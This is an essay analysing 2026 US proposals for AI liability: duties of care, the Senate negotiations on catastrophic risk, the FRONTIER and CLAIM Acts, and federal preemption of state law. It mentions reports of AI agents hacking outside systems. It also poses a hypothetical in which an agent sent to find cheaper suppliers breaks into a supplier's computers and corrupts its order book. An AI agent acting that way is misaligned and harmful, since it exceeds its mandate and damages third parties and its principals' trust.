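Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill of nearly 300 pages on March 18, 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026). She named it the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her office's summary in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a duty of care on AI developers "to prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users" when they design, develop and operate their platforms.

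News reports describe a narrower duty than that summary suggests. According to MeriTalk, the duty applies to chatbot developers, who would have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm tied to how the system is designed to operate. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) likewise refers to harms "stemming from design features". An obvious target would be a company that programmed a companion chatbot to plead with lonely teenagers not to log off.

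The duty protects only users, so it would not help the San Francisco woman who said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan violence against her. It also would not help most victims of a pathogen or a cyberattack. For risks of that kind, the draft relies mainly on a testing program in the Department of Energy.

Outsiders might have a claim under another part of the draft, which would let the U.S. attorney general, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs sue developers on the same four grounds as the AI LEAD Act. A third provision would require social media and other covered platforms to use reasonable care in designing features that increase minors' online activity. The draft therefore contains at least two duties of care and a product liability regime, and a company that sells a chatbot to teenagers could be subject to more than one of them.

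The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the chatbot duty, because a breach would count as an unfair or deceptive practice, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It is less clear whether the FTC would also define the duty. An outline that Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published in December 2025 would have required the agency to write rules and companies to assess their platforms' risks regularly. Neither requirement appears in the entry on the duty in the March *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Without rules to check its chatbot against, a company would have to learn what care means from the FTC's cases, as companies did with data security before the Wyndham suit.

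Axios reported that Blackburn had worked with the White House on the draft. Two days after she released it, the White House published its own framework. According to The Daily Signal, Blackburn's draft made the chatbot's developer responsible for safety, while the White House framework put that responsibility on parents. Blackburn told the outlet that some House members thought a duty of care would infringe free speech.

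### The Senate talks of September 2026

By September, senators were discussing a duty of care aimed at preventing catastrophes. Reports of AI agents hacking outside systems and public warnings from researchers who had left leading companies had increased the pressure to act. The negotiators included Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, the top Democrat in the talks.

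Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Reuters, September 11) that the proposal would create a duty of care for developers of the most advanced models. They would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, and to let companies challenge that decision in federal court.

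Three days later, Rozen (2026) added in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. Reuters could not determine what would qualify as "reasonable".

In a negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the company was careless. Under this plan, the company would have to show a government official that it was being careful, before anyone had been hurt. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have placed a similar burden on developers, but those drafts required them to vouch for the model, while this plan would require them to defend their own precautions.

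If the secretary asks a developer for proof, the developer might send records of eight weeks of biological testing. The secretary might accept them or decide that a careful company would have tested for twelve weeks. If the statute did not define "reasonable", a court would probably rely on the common law, which offers limited help with a model that has not been released.

The official who told the developer what the standard required might also be able to stop its product. The fear of selective enforcement is therefore stronger here than it was under SB 1047, where the attorney general had to persuade a judge. How much a court could protect the developer would depend on details that the negotiators had not settled. If the government had to ask a judge for an order, the company could usually release its model while it waited for the ruling. If the secretary could block the model and the company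 had to sue, it might lose months even with a good case. Judges also tend to defer to agencies on technical findings.

The negotiators did not agree on which catastrophes to cover. Cruz wrote that he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Senator Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, wanted experts at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their usefulness in sophisticated cyberattacks as well. A bill limited to Cruz's list would not have covered the hacking incidents that had helped start the talks.

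On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week. The next day, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described a "rocky road ahead", partly because of Cantwell's concerns. The negotiators also had little time, since the House planned to meet for only one week before the November 3 elections. On September 14, President Trump said that existing authorities were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign a bill.

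### Proposals after the talks

The next proposals concentrated on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley called for new AI regulation, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed making both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. This duty of care covers a single danger and is more specific than a general duty about what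 a developer must control.

On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

The difference would matter if a small firm told an AI agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent broke into a supplier's computers to read its price list and corrupted the order book. The developer might have done as much as any competitor to test the agent for hacking and train it to stay out of other people's systems. Under the Hawley-Murphy proposal, the developer could then argue that its limits were reasonable. Under Trahan's draft that would be no defense, and the supplier would not have to find out how the developer had tested the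 agent. The drawback is that developers may withhold useful abilities, which is Ramakrishnan's concern about strict liability generally.

Cantwell published a framework on catastrophic risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She had made clear in September that she thought meaningful legislation would require expert testing of the most powerful models.

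Democrats then won control of both chambers in the November elections. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that they are preparing bills on independent testing, consumer safeguards and company liability, which could follow when they take over in January 2027. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

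### The FRONTIER Act's alternative

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July House bill from Representative Lori Trahan's office, relies on audits, reports and emergency orders rather than a duty of care. It defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as California's SB 53.

Licensed verification organizations would assess whether a very large developer's safety protocol, governance and risk monitoring were adequate. The audits in the early version of SB 53 would not have judged adequacy. Birch, the imaginary developer that tested for four days, might have passed one of those audits but should fail this assessment.

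The FRONTIER Act doesn't avoid the vagueness problem. The assessor has to consider whether the developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and somebody must decide what is acceptable. A jury would face much the same question under a duty of care. The assessor has technical training and sees the evidence before a disaster, but a jury does not depend on the AI industry for future business.

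The two approaches could also work together. An assessor's report that a developer's testing was inadequate would be strong evidence in a negligence suit, if the injured person could obtain it and federal law still allowed the suit.

### Why the duty is tied to preemption

Most federal AI proposals would preempt, or override, some state law, because companies want one set of rules and some legislators will support a federal standard only if it replaces the states'. States have passed laws with specific requirements, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports and Illinois's outside audits. If Congress replaced these laws with a general duty of reasonable care, the specific requirements would disappear at once, while courts and officials might need years to work out what the new duty required.

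The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 House discussion draft that Hujber summarized for the policy group SSTI, would displace much more state law than some other proposals.

| Proposal | State law it would displace | State law it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Only law that conflicts with it | Stronger protections |
| Blackburn's draft | Certain AI regulations | More protective laws, and perhaps many general consumer protection laws |
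| Great American AI Act | Laws on developing AI models | Common-law remedies, general laws, and laws on using or deploying AI |
| Senate talks | States' own laws on certain risks from AI models | Not settled |

Blackburn's draft includes a savings clause, which preserves other laws and lets states add stricter rules. Barnes & Thornburg points out that the draft will therefore not produce the uniformity Blackburn advertised as "one federal rulebook".

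The most important question for injured people is whether preemption would also end ordinary negligence suits, which mostly arise under state law. The answer can depend on a few words in the federal statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst during a heart procedure. Congress had barred states from imposing "requirements" on medical devices that differed from the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that a negligence suit imposes such a requirement, so the patient could not sue over a device that federal regulators had specifically approved. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a man whose wife was killed by a boat propeller could sue, because Congress had barred only a state "law or regulation" on boat safety and had expressly preserved common-law liability.

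A bill that followed the first model could create a duty of care and still leave victims worse off. For example, Congress might make the commerce secretary the only enforcer of the duty and bar states from imposing any other requirement concerning biological risks. If a carelessly tested AI model then helped somebody release a pathogen, the secretary could act against the developer, but the victims might have no claim. The Great American AI Act avoids this by preserving common-law remedies, and any bill with a federal duty of care should do the same or give victims a federal right to sue.

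A court might also strike down the federal duties and leave the preemption of state law in place. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* raises this concern about the FRONTIER Act, which does not make preemption depend on the duties. Courts usually remove only the invalid part of a statute. If a trade group persuaded a court that the disclosure rules violated the First Amendment, states might remain unable to enforce their own rules, with no federal rules in their place. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence providing that the preemption ends if the duties do. A duty of care would need the same protection, since xAI's suit against Colorado shows that companies will challenge such a duty.

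### Liability, standards or one national law

The White House prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. In March 2026 it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard to displace state regulation, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *The Trump AI National Policy Framework* (2026). The law firm named Colorado's Act and SB 53 as possible targets of such a statute or of the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety was to make sure that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that liability works better than new rules.

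Existing law does not do what Bessent described. Careful developers are generally not liable in negligence, and careless ones may escape liability when a stranger misuses the model. Bessent's statement, taken literally, is closer to Trahan's draft. Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, but "no one could be liable under current law". The main federal hacking statute, for instance, requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an agent acts on its own.

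The White House has not relied entirely on courts. In October its Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The Force demanded careful conduct after an accident but did not give victims a legal claim.

The leading developers have proposed new federal institutions. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls for a national framework that builds on the consensus in state laws, with federal bodies able to evaluate frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors its plan depended on. Anthropic proposed a testing regime modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's. Both plans would rely more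 on expert evaluation than on a jury's judgment of reasonable care.

Safety and consumer groups want the government to write the standards. On September 16, two days after the second Reuters report, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations urged the Senate to let "the government, not AI companies" set binding rules. They also called for mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had sponsored SB 1047 and its duty of care. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) warns that if companies can define safety on their own terms, "there are no standards". Under the framework, government examiners would test models and check that each developer's protocol is adequate and that the developer follows it.

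That criticism applies more to disclosure laws like SB 53 than to a duty of care, under which a court or an official can later find a company's precautions inadequate. Still, the groups are right that a company can act on its own view of what is reasonable for a long time before anybody overrules it, and that for a catastrophe this may be too late. But for dangers that nobody can yet measure well, government examiners would have to make the same uncertain judgments as everyone else. The AI LEAD Act's treatment of safety rules sensibly combines specific standards with a general duty.

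The groups and free-market critics disagree most sharply about whether federal law should preempt state law. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute in response to Cantwell's framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law could benefit consumers and industry but must be "unifying" and preemptive, because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would accept preemption only for the functions Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and only if the federal framework is strong. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but thinks the bill as written would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

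Londono's argument is strongest where state laws conflict or where many small companies have to follow all of them. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois are very similar and apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to meet two reporting deadlines. A general duty of care could produce more serious inconsistency, since juries in different states might disagree about how much testing is enough. But developers already face that risk under ordinary negligence law, and a federal statute that preserved common-law suits would not remove it.
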